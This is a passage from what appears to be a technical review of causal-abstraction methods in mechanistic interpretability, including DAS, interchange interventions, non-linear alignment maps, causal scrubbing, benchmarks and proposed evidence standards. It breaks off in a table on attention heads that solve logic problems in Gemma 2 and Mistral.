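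Distance from ordinary states didn't identify the successful swaps that depended on a planted path. On the same task, two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5, so these swaps were, if anything, closer to ordinary states than other successful swaps. Liu and Chen had better results when they restricted each later feed-forward unit to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the path pushed individual units out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of units was unusual.

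In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful swaps. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on verb agreement in one setting that barred DAS from the directions where it would normally find the variable. These low rates are compatible with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that DAS usually exceeds the whole state, because a swap can overshoot while every later unit stays within its range. Much of the excess also came from changes in attention, which Liu and Chen's test doesn't restrict.

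### A high score for *lexrel*

Suppose DAS finds a direction for *lexrel* with an IIA near 100% on new sentences, including pairs that differ in negation. A hidden path that pushes directly towards one answer can't explain this score, because the later layers must respond to the swapped signal differently depending on "not". The score is good evidence of what those layers can do with such a signal.

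A successful swap is much weaker evidence that the network itself supplies the signal at that location. In GPT-2, the heads in layers 9 to 11 use the order of the names, and the swap in the feed-forward component worked by sending them a false signal about that order. DAS had found a variable that the later layers use, but in a component that normally contributes nothing useful to it. The same could easily happen with *lexrel*. Probes could decode it almost everywhere in BERT, so nearly every location has some direction that varies with it and could form the disconnected half of an illusory direction.

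Comparing DAS with a swap of the whole state can help, but only on pairs where both sentences contain "not" or neither does. If a direction changes the answer on those pairs and the whole-state swap doesn't, the direction has probably created at least part of its effect. The comparison can mislead when only one sentence contains "not", as with the base "holding flowers, so holding plants" and the source "not holding plants, so not holding flowers". Both are entailments, but swapping only *lexrel* should give "neutral". If the location also holds the negation, swapping the whole state also transfers "not" and leaves the answer at "entailment". A learned direction that gives "neutral" here may simply have separated *lexrel* from "not", which is what DAS is for.

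Agreement with a direction from another method also doesn't rule out an inflated effect. In Lu and colleagues' addition study, DAS directions had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.91 with sparse autoencoder features. An inflated effect can occur with similarities in that range. If a feature points along the change in the state, at 60 degrees to the gradient, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the feature and the gradient. Its cosine similarity to the feature is then cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and swapping along it has 1.5 times the effect of swapping the whole state.

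## Can the same network be matched to many different programs?

DAS can only rotate the coordinates of an internal state before swapping part of that state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation of the state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that when all such transformations are allowed, and under a few assumptions, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between those algorithms.

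### A map that applies the rule itself

An alignment map converts a state into new numbers, some of which stand for the program's variables. To swap a variable, the experimenter converts the base and source states, copies the source's number for that variable into the converted base state, and converts the result back.

Suppose a network for the negation task has computed the answer by some layer. Its state there consists of two numbers, A and N. A is 1 for "entailment" and 0 for "neutral", and N is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. The later layers output A and ignore N. They don't use *Lexrel*, so a test for it at this layer should fail.

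One map keeps N and replaces A with 1 − A whenever N is 1. This undoes the reversal, so the first new number always equals *lexrel*. Applying the map twice restores the original state. In one example, the base is "holding flowers, so holding plants" and the source is "not holding plants, so not holding flowers".

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Base state (A, N) | 1 | 0 |
| Source state (A, N) | 1 | 1 |
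| Base after the map (*lexrel*, N) | 1 | 0 |
| Source after the map (*lexrel*, N) | 0 | 1 |
| Base with the source's *lexrel* | 0 | 0 |
| Result converted back (A, N) | 0 | 0 |

The network now outputs "neutral", as the program does, and the other ordered pairs of cases succeed too. The IIA is 100%, although the later layers only output A. The map removed the reversal before the swap and reapplied it afterwards.

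A linear swap can't do this. Suppose the base and source both have the answer 1 in one pair and both have the answer 0 in another, and only the sources contain "not". *Lexrel* differs within each pair, so swapping it should flip the base's answer. A therefore has to fall in the first pair and rise in the second. But in both pairs the source's state differs from the base's only in N, and by the same amount, so a linear swap changes A by the same amount in both.

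### Why the result covers every algorithm

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
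- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The last one narrows the claim, since "any algorithm" has to mean any algorithm with the same answers as the network. The proof then builds a map layer by layer:

1. Give every state that can reach the layer new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the state. There are more than enough real numbers for this.
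2. Assign one coordinate to each variable. The coordinate identifies the state, and the state identifies the input, so we can run the algorithm on that input and read off the variable's value.
3. Swap a coordinate. In most cases no input produces the resulting combination, so the map is still free to convert it back into any unused state.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and convert the combination into a state from which the network gives that answer.

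Steps 2 and 4 run the algorithm inside the map, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

### Random networks that pass

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They started with the equality task, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects match. IIA for the program that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. The non-linear maps therefore removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network holds these variables.

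They then tested a network with random weights. It had learned nothing, so the theorem's last assumption didn't hold, but the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs.

The exception was a program that stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This looks like a limit of the maps rather than the theorem. A map trained on 1,000 swaps fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but a map trained on 1.28 million swaps did not exceed 55% even on its training data.

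The language model experiments tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task with Mary and John. The program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps matched the program perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. They also matched it, somewhat less accurately, to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

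Training changed how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task at about step 3,000. A map with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the IIA of a powerful one. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat drawn to linear maps for this reason, but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task.

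### The probe problem returns

We have seen that a non-linear probe can compute XOR from copies of its two inputs. The probe's computation doesn't affect the network's output, but the computation inside an alignment map does, because the experimenter converts the result back into a state and runs the network on it. Interventions can therefore mislead us too, since a powerful map can write the right answer into the network.

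Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and that the same choice now arises for maps. Testing on an untrained copy of the network, a control used for probes, also works for maps. If maps of the same kind do equally well on the untrained copy, their score is not evidence of what the network learned.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example of a more general form of this difficulty. Sofia believes that one quantity causes another, so she predicts that setting the second to 5 will leave the first unchanged. Omar sets the second to 5, and the first changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on both, and accepts his experiment only when the first stays the same. Her prediction can't fail, because she uses it to decide what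 counts as an intervention. The paper proves that under such a rule, every model that fits the data collected without interventions passes. An unrestricted search for alignment maps comes close to this, because it counts a change to the network's state as a swap of *lexrel* if the network then gives the answer that the program predicts.

### More than one answer with simple maps

A network can have more than one explanation even when complex maps are ruled out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested two programs for XOR against groups of units, without rotating the activations, and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each program.

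They also worked in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and then assigning a logic gate to each unit. They found 85 such sub-networks, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

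These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same program at two locations as two incompatible explanations, but a network that carries a variable from one layer to the next will have it at both. Two different programs also passed, which is more serious. They may have passed partly because XOR has only four input combinations and a one-bit answer, so a wrong program has few chances to fail. Larger tasks offer more chances, but the same study still found 3,209 working sub-networks in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

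### Two inputs that always agree

A program can also pass every swap and still have the wrong input as the cause. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. In a simple version, the network computes m = x₁, the program computes m = x₂, and both output m. The only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so m always has the same value in the network and the program, and setting m to another value has the same effect in each. The program is a valid abstraction, but it computes m from x₂, which the network ignores. If we allow the input (0, 1), the network returns 0 and the program returns 1.

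The negation task has the same feature, because "not" occurs in both sentences or in neither. A program that checks the premise for "not" and one that checks the hypothesis make the same predictions about every swap of the resulting variable. A network that detects "not" in only one of the sentences would therefore pass the test for both programs.

In the comments, one reader suggests that an explanation should include the conditions under which it holds, here x₁ = x₂. The post's author replies that this would make the program's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, since we still wouldn't know which input matters. But we can find out by changing x₁ and x₂ separately. For the negation task, this means running the network on sentence pairs with only one "not", or swapping the states of one "not" and leaving the other alone. The puzzle is a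 serious objection to a definition that considers only the allowed inputs, but it is less of a problem for an experimenter who can test other inputs.

### Should we allow only linear maps?

The most common response to the theorem is to keep the maps linear, and one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They used two programs that always give the same answer, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", where A, B and C each record whether two objects match. They trained one network to follow the first program and another to follow the second, then tested both programs on both networks. These are the approximate IIAs at the second layer:

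| Network follows | Program tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 1.00 | near 1 |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 0.75 | near 1 |
| B and (A or C) | B and (A or C) | 1.00 | near 1 |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 0.65 | near 1 |

The linear maps identified the right program each time, but the non-linear maps couldn't distinguish between the two programs. Even with linear maps, the wrong program scored above the roughly 0.5 expected from an inert location. The comparison also favors linear maps, because the training had forced each variable into its own group of units. It shows that linear maps can distinguish between programs when the encoding is linear, but not that ordinary training produces linear encodings.

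An independent reason to expect linear encodings is that a layer typically begins by multiplying the state by a matrix, so it can pick up a variable that lies along a direction without further computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues mention that neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb. They also give a counterexample in which small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the length of the vector. No rotation separates the two. When they wrote, nobody had found a variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly in this way.

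If we allow only linear maps, a swap may fail just because the encoding is non-linear. A successful swap is more informative than it would be with a powerful map, but it may still have worked through a path the network doesn't normally use.

Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose instead allowing only maps that fit known linguistic rules, such as vowel harmony in Turkish. This restriction would exclude many arbitrary maps, but it assumes that the network's variables resemble the linguist's, which is often what the experiment is meant to test.

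### Do the maps work on new inputs?

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, no map they tried worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map's IIA was still perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high. The maps for the untrained model had presumably memorised which states lead to which names.

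This is a useful control, but it only detects maps that memorise. In the equality task, each object is a list of four random numbers, so almost every test input is new, yet the maps for the random network still scored above 80%. A random network can preserve its inputs well enough for a map to learn to compare them. The map for the network with A and N would also work for any pair of words, because it applies the rule itself. A convincing match must therefore perform well on new inputs, but doing so doesn't show that the network, rather than the map, does the computing.

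### Implementing a program and explaining a network

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the mapping to respect causes and effects. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

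They accept the conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, which they define relative to a chosen class of maps. They argue that we can learn from even a contrived map how to control the network in the program's terms. But they deny that every implemented program explains the network. An explanation also has to help us predict what the network will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works will rarely do that.

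Their example resembles the network with A and N. A circuit for the equality task computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. A map can reconstruct that value from the other two, so the circuit implements the program that compares both pairs, although most people would hesitate to say that it solves the task that way.

In the negation network, the later layers read only A, so the network would still answer correctly if we overwrote N with 0. Someone who believed that the later layers combine *lexrel* with N would instead expect errors on negated sentences. Those errors appear only if we make the change through the map, which also rewrites A.

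Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others as evidence that better-chosen variables help with prediction. The study used only linear maps, and the variables it located helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But Geiger and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing the maps in advance. They expect the right restriction on the maps to depend on the kind of system, the task and how the system learns.

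### Different programs for different inputs

Several programs may also pass because the network does different things with different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues account for this with a hypothesis that combines programs, each applied to a different subset of the inputs. For the sum x + y + z, a combined program might add x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is medium-sized.

Any inputs left over go to a trivial program, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. It passes every swap but doesn't show how the network reached the answer. The hypothesis is therefore scored on both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and coverage, which is the share of inputs assigned to programs other than the trivial one. If every input goes to the trivial program, faithfulness is perfect but coverage is zero. Coverage rises to 100% if every input goes to one detailed program, though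 some swaps usually fail.

To assign the inputs, the researchers choose a minimum faithfulness and run swaps between all pairs of inputs for each program. A greedy search then finds the largest group of inputs on which any one program meets the minimum, removes that group, and repeats.

They tested this on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on two tasks, adding three numbers and evaluating formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". The second task has 64 possible inputs. The model might evaluate the formula from the inside out or first rewrite it as "X or not Y". At layer 10, with no failed swaps allowed, single programs covered at most half of the inputs. Some combinations of programs covered 75%, and one covered 88%, or 56 inputs.

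Some of this gain is automatic, because the search starts with the largest group that any single program can cover, and adding another program can't reduce that coverage. The search also uses the results of the swaps to assign inputs to groups. So, as with the cliques in BERT, the groups would be better evidence of separate mechanisms if some simple property of a new input predicted its group.

The result depends as much on the tolerance for failed swaps as on the choice of programs. When the researchers allowed 20% of swaps to fail, every program for the formula task, alone or combined with others, covered all 64 inputs. At that tolerance, the test can't show whether a model evaluates the formula from the inside out or rewrites it first.

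### What "uses" can still mean

The theorem undermines the part of the definition of use that requires the experimenter to change the variable's encoded value "and nothing else". In the network with A and N, the swap of *lexrel* overwrote the final answer, and this looked like a change to *lexrel* alone only because of the map. The claim that a network uses a variable is therefore definite only once we have specified which maps we accept as descriptions of the network's states.

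When the maps are fixed, two successful programs can be compatible. BERT passed the swap tests for *lexrel* and, almost as well, those for the identity of a single word. Its answer can depend on the relation even if that layer stores only the words. Two programs may also share a variable and differ elsewhere, so the evidence can support the variable without supporting either program as a whole.

"(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" do conflict, since they have different intermediate variables. If both pass equally well, we have no grounds for saying the network uses "A or C" rather than "A and B". Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They compare it to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same result for every experiment. The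 comparison holds only in part, because two programs that pass the same sample of swaps may predict different results for the next one.

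## What should a study report before it claims that a variable is used?

Researchers have not agreed on what evidence is needed to claim that a network uses a variable. Several groups have proposed standards, but a network can pass one group's test and fail another's. Some standards compare the network's intermediate states with those of the logical program, others compare only the answers, and one is mainly about how researchers word their claims.

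### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a probe's accuracy. The second covers interventions, which show what happens on average when an experimenter changes a state. The third covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the network would have answered this question differently if one state had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

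A pilot study compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. It did not count how many results were false. The study ranked claims by their verbs, so "encodes" could count as a third-rung claim even if its author meant only that a probe can read the variable. A paper whose only evidence is a probe can avoid this ambiguity by calling the variable "decodable".

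Joshi and colleagues also misreport a result from the amnesic probing study. Deleting part of speech clearly hurt BERT's accuracy at predicting words, but they write in an appendix that the effect was minimal. Only deleting phrase boundaries had so little effect.

A study should report the quantity it measures, the interventions it allows, and the rival hypotheses its evidence can't distinguish. For the perfect score on the negation task, the quantity is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the program's. The interventions swap values along linear directions at layer 9 of a fine-tuned BERT, at the first token, [CLS]. The remaining hypotheses include that the state holds *lexrel* and that it holds the two words themselves.

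A successful swap shows that changing a state is enough to change the answer, but not that the network needs that state. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse testing in both directions. The experimenter copies the state from an intact run into an altered one to see whether the right answer returns, and from the altered run into the intact one to see whether that answer disappears.

They regard the third rung as very hard to reach because a counterfactual requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for the network's own states. A network that runs without randomness is itself a complete causal model, so rerunning the same input with one altered state gives the exact counterfactual answer. It is harder to tell whether the altered state represents "the same input, but with *lexrel* reversed".

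### Checking the steps as well as the answers

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms for judging whether a program describes a network, and applies them to a transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a formula with two terms in each clause, such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)". It is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes every clause true. This example is satisfiable because both clauses are true when b is true. The two-layer transformer classified formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables as satisfiable or not, with 99.76% accuracy.

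The researchers' program first splits the formula into clauses. It then evaluates the formula under different choices of truth values and answers "satisfiable" if any choice makes the formula true. The evaluation takes place in 34 hidden units. In a simple version of the program, each unit is active if at least one of a certain set of choices makes the formula true. A more complex version describes each unit with a decision tree, which lets some choices make the unit less active.

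To compare program and network, we need one function that translates states into symbols and another that translates symbols back into states. The last three columns give the error rates, as upper 95% confidence bounds:

| Axiom | What has to agree | Splitting into clauses | Evaluation, simple version | Evaluation, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's result after all steps so far, and the network's translated state | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
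| Component equivalence | The same, but the program performs only the latest step, starting from the network's previous state | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's usual answer, and its answer when the program performs all steps so far | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | The same, but the program performs only the latest step | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% |

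The decision trees describe the hidden units better, but the simple version preserves the network's answers better, so a study that compared only answers would have picked the simple version. The 18.2% includes every formula with at least one wrong unit out of 34, so the average unit could be wrong on as few as 0.5% of formulas.

A study should test prefixes as well as single steps because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of them.

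The replaceability scores depend on how the program's result is translated back into network states. The researchers count a unit as active above 0.5, but set active units to 2 when they write the result into the network. Without this boost, 13.5% of answers changed with the simple version and 24.9% with the decision trees. Results also depend on how a match is defined. The researchers tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, and it matched perfectly when they counted intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on the answer. When they instead rounded the states to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input.

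Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange intervention accuracy never compares intermediate states directly, but their own axioms can miss an unused variable that a swap would expose. The earlier network copies p to its output and holds "p and q" in a unit R with an outgoing weight of zero. Suppose the program proposed to explain it computes r = "p and q" and answers "r or (p and not q)", which always equals p. All the intermediate values match, and replacing the network's steps with the program's never changes the answer, so the program satisfies all four axioms without error. But if p and q are both 1 and a swap sets r and R to 0, the program's answer changes to 0 while the network's stays at 1. Palumbo and colleagues themselves call the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

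### Replacing a state with an equivalent one

Causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) also tests whether the answer stays the same, but it uses states that the network itself produced. The experimenter replaces each state with another that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. To test for *lexrel*, we could replace the state for "flowers, so plants" with the one for "not pugs, so not dogs". Both pairs go from specific to general, so the answer to the first should remain "entailment". If the location held the final answer instead, the answer would change to "neutral".

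Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used causal scrubbing on a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. Given a shuffled list of a tree's 15 edges, a starting point and a goal, the network names the nodes on the path between them. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers proposed that it works backward from the goal, climbing one edge per layer after the first. If so, the attention head in layer 4, for example, should supply the node three edges above the goal.

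To test this, they replaced that head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place. They measured the result by the share of performance that survives:

recovered share = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss)

The random loss comes from a model that gives every token the same probability. If the original loss is 0.1, the random loss 3.0 and the scrubbed loss 0.39, the recovered share is (0.39 − 3.0)/(0.1 − 3.0) = 90%.

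For paths of up to five edges, the network recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the heads in the first four layers well, but scrubbing the last two heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore limit their claim about those two heads to shorter paths. On longer paths, the network also works backward from other nodes in parallel and merges the results.

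If the recovered share is high, the head doesn't carry other information that varies among the chosen trees and affects the answer. But a head with no effect on the answer would also score 100%, because replacing its output changes nothing. A study that uses scrubbing therefore also needs to replace the head's output with one from a tree with a different node, and check that the answer changes as the program predicts.

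### Two uses of the whole-state swap

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for locating variables on the same tasks. Each entry consists of a location, a reversible transformation of the state there, and a choice of which transformed numbers should carry the variable. On most tasks, the score is the IIA on fixed pairs of inputs, using only inputs that the model answers correctly. The final ranking uses a hidden test set.

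The pairs separate variables that researchers could easily confuse. In the multiple-choice tasks, the model may first work out the answer's place in the list and then look up its letter. Suppose the base has options labelled A, B, C and D, with the right answer in fourth place, and the source has options labelled W, X, Y and Z, with the right answer in second place. Swapping in the place from the source should make the model answer "B", whereas swapping in the letter should make it answer "X".

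Two methods can rank differently depending on whether a study averages over layers or reports the best layer. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 76% across layers for the place variable, while whole-state swaps averaged 43%. DAS also had the higher average for the letter variable, but at their best layers, whole-state swaps reached 100% and DAS reached 94%.

Mueller and colleagues treat the whole-state swap as a baseline to beat. Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as a reference for what the network itself does, and attribute any learned effect beyond it to the training objective. They recommend three steps wherever a study reports a learned effect:

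1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same location, with a confidence interval. Measure it alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect that the location adds.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this effect. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If only the learned swap has an effect above zero, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

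They also recommend repeating the learned swap with later attention weights held fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs per test pair and no further training. These are some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the sentiment of short texts, as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input:

| Location | Learned direction | Whole state | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | no excess |
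| last layer, final position | 2.98 | 1 | large excess |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | 0.49 | at most 0.04 | no evidence that the network uses this location |

Holding attention fixed removed only 12% of the effect at "very", so a suspicious effect doesn't have to depend on changes in attention. The check doesn't test whether the direction is right, and it can miss a contribution that requires three or more parts of the sentence together.

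Which use of the whole-state swap is appropriate depends on what differs within a pair. When both the place and the letter differ, a method may outperform the whole-state swap by separating them, as with *lexrel* and "not". When only the tested variable differs, a learned effect larger than that of the whole-state swap is a reason for suspicion. A study should therefore report results for the two kinds of pair separately.

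The benchmark's hardest variable is the carry in two-digit addition. If the base is 17 + 25, swapping in the carry from the source 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Given how the pairs were built, a location that has no effect on the answer would score about 25%. On Gemma 2, all the methods averaged between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They can't tell whether Gemma 2 lacks a carry variable or encodes it in a way that their methods miss. On Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged 54%.

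*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains on the benchmark's variable tasks from methods that use non-linear functions. A powerful function can compute the variable on its own, so we can't interpret these gains without knowing how the same kind of function scores on an untrained network.

### Networks with a known structure

A positive control is a case where we know the answer is "yes". For a test of *lexrel*, this is a network we built to use *lexrel*. If the test doesn't detect *lexrel* in that network, failing to detect it in another network is weak evidence that the other network doesn't use it.

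Suppose we think a network has a 50% chance of using the variable, and the test gives a false positive for 5% of networks that don't use it. If the test detects use in 95% of the networks that do, a negative result lowers the probability of use from 50% to 5%. If it detects use in only half of them, a negative result lowers the probability to just 34%.

Interchange intervention training can build such a network. Geiger and colleagues assign each variable of a program to a part of the network, then perform swaps during training. They adjust the weights whenever the network's answer after a swap differs from the program's. If the training loss reaches zero over all pairs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

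Zero loss isn't necessary for an IIA of 100%. A single training step on one failed swap raised the IIA of the earlier network for "p and q" from 81.25% to 100%, although its loss was still above zero.

This training can leave other parts of the network that still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network has three units a, b and c that all hold x and outputs 3a + 2 + 5b − 5c. If we assign x to a, every swap of a gives the program's result. But with x = 1 in the base and x = 2 in the source, swapping b changes the output from 5 to 10.

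Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore also swapped the unassigned parts during training in *InterpBench* and penalised any change in the output. They built 86 small transformers with known structures this way. They trained the 16 main ones until every validation swap of an assigned part gave the program's answer and no swap of an unassigned part changed the output. In networks trained without the penalty, some unassigned parts had large effects on the output.

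Comparing a method with random scores on a network whose circuit is known can reveal problems not visible in ordinary scores. Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits, the parts and connections responsible for a task. One method, which measures the exact effect of patching each connection, found the circuit that most closely reproduced GPT-2's behaviour on the task with Mary and John. But on a network with a known circuit, its AUROC for identifying the right connections was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores. They ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure.

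The control networks need checking too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to build 30 more. Of these, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, one exceeded the time limit for compiling, and eight were usable. A test that succeeds on the networks built by Gupta and colleagues could still miss a variable spread across directions in a pretrained model, because those networks have variables assigned to whole attention heads and feed-forward components.

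### Claims and minimum evidence

No single proposal covers all three claims, so the table combines existing proposals with controls from earlier studies. "Published" means that researchers have proposed or used the requirement, and "inferred" means that it follows from their results but they did not recommend it. Treating the rows together as a minimum standard is also an inference. Each stronger claim also needs the evidence for the weaker ones.

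| Claim | Minimum evidence | Rival explanation excluded | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | A probe predicts the variable on new inputs and does much worse with random labels | The probe memorised the labels | Published: Hewitt and Liang |
| Encoded | The probe does worse on an untrained copy of the network | The input alone makes the variable readable | Published: Belinkov |
| Used | Swaps succeed both when the answer should change and when it should stay the same, with separate scores | The location is inert, or the swap pushes towards one answer | Inferred from the balanced pairs of Mueller and colleagues |
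| Used | Swaps succeed on pairs for which rival variables predict different answers | The location holds the final answer or another related variable | Published: Mueller and colleagues |
| Used | The learned effect doesn't exceed that of the whole state when only the tested variable differs | The training objective created the excess | Published: Tanyel and Ayvaz; the restriction on pairs is inferred |
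| Used | The researchers fix the kind of map in advance, and it fails on an untrained network | The map computes the variable | Inferred from Sutter and colleagues |
| Not used at the tested locations | The same test finds the variable in a network built to use it | The test is too weak | Inferred from Gupta and colleagues |
| Computes by the rule | Intermediate states match the program at every step | The network reaches the same answers by other steps | Published: Palumbo and colleagues |
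| Computes by the rule | Swaps of several variables at once succeed, and swaps of unassigned parts change nothing | A backup or a part outside the program does some of the work | Published: Méloux and colleagues |
| Computes by the rule | Other programs with the same answers fail the same tests | The tests can't distinguish between the programs | Inferred from Joshi and colleagues |

None of the proposals sets a general pass mark. Palumbo and colleagues report error rates and leave the acceptable level to the analyst, and the benchmark only ranks methods. Researchers therefore have to set their own tolerance for each test before they see the scores.

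## Do pretrained language models pass these tests on logic problems?

Fine-tuned BERT passed swap tests on rules that researchers had trained it to follow. The results for models without such training are less clear. Researchers have located parts of these models that carry information from a logic question to its answer, and changing those parts changes the answer. But in most of these experiments, a part that held only the answer would also have passed.

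Some of the models had only pretraining. Others also had instruction training, in which developers train a model on requests and good responses. Those responses may include worked logic problems, so results from instruction-trained models are weaker evidence of what a model learns from general text alone.

### Two rules and three facts

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied three pretrained models: Mistral 7B and the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, where the numbers give the parameters in billions. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a new problem such as this one:

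- Rules: K or L implies M. R implies S.
- Facts: K is true. L is false. R is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of M?

The model should answer with a short proof that begins "K is true" and ends with the value of M. The researchers concentrated on the first letter because the model has to do most of the reasoning before writing it. It must find the rule that concludes M, look up K and L, and pick the fact that determines M's value. If the question were about S, the proof would begin with R instead. On problems with "or", Gemma 2 9B wrote about 83% of the proofs correctly and Mistral about 70%. Gemma 2 27B, which was also tested on problems with "and", got 86% right.

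To find the parts responsible, the researchers changed the question from M to S and copied the outputs of single attention heads from one run into the other. A head matches its query against the keys of earlier positions and copies value vectors from the best matches. The heads with the largest effects fall into four groups. In Gemma 2 9B, they work in this order:

1. Four heads in layers 19 to 23 attend from the letter in the question to the rule that concludes it. The main one puts over 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
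2. Three heads in layers 20 to 24 carry the result to the last position, where the answer begins.
3. Four heads in layers 24 to 26 attend to the facts. One of them puts about 60% of its attention on the relevant fact.
4. Two heads in layers 28 and 30 attend to the letter with which the proof should begin. The one in layer 30 gives it about 80% of its attention.

Feed-forward components had little effect, apart from the one in the first layer. When the model then wrote out the rule, it used the first and last groups again.

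### What thirteen heads are enough for

To test whether these 13 heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues asked the model about M while holding all the other attention heads at their outputs from the run about S. A score of 1 means K leads R by as much as in a normal run, and −1 means R leads K by the same amount. They then repeated the test, each time also holding one group of the 13 heads fixed.

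| Heads left free | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
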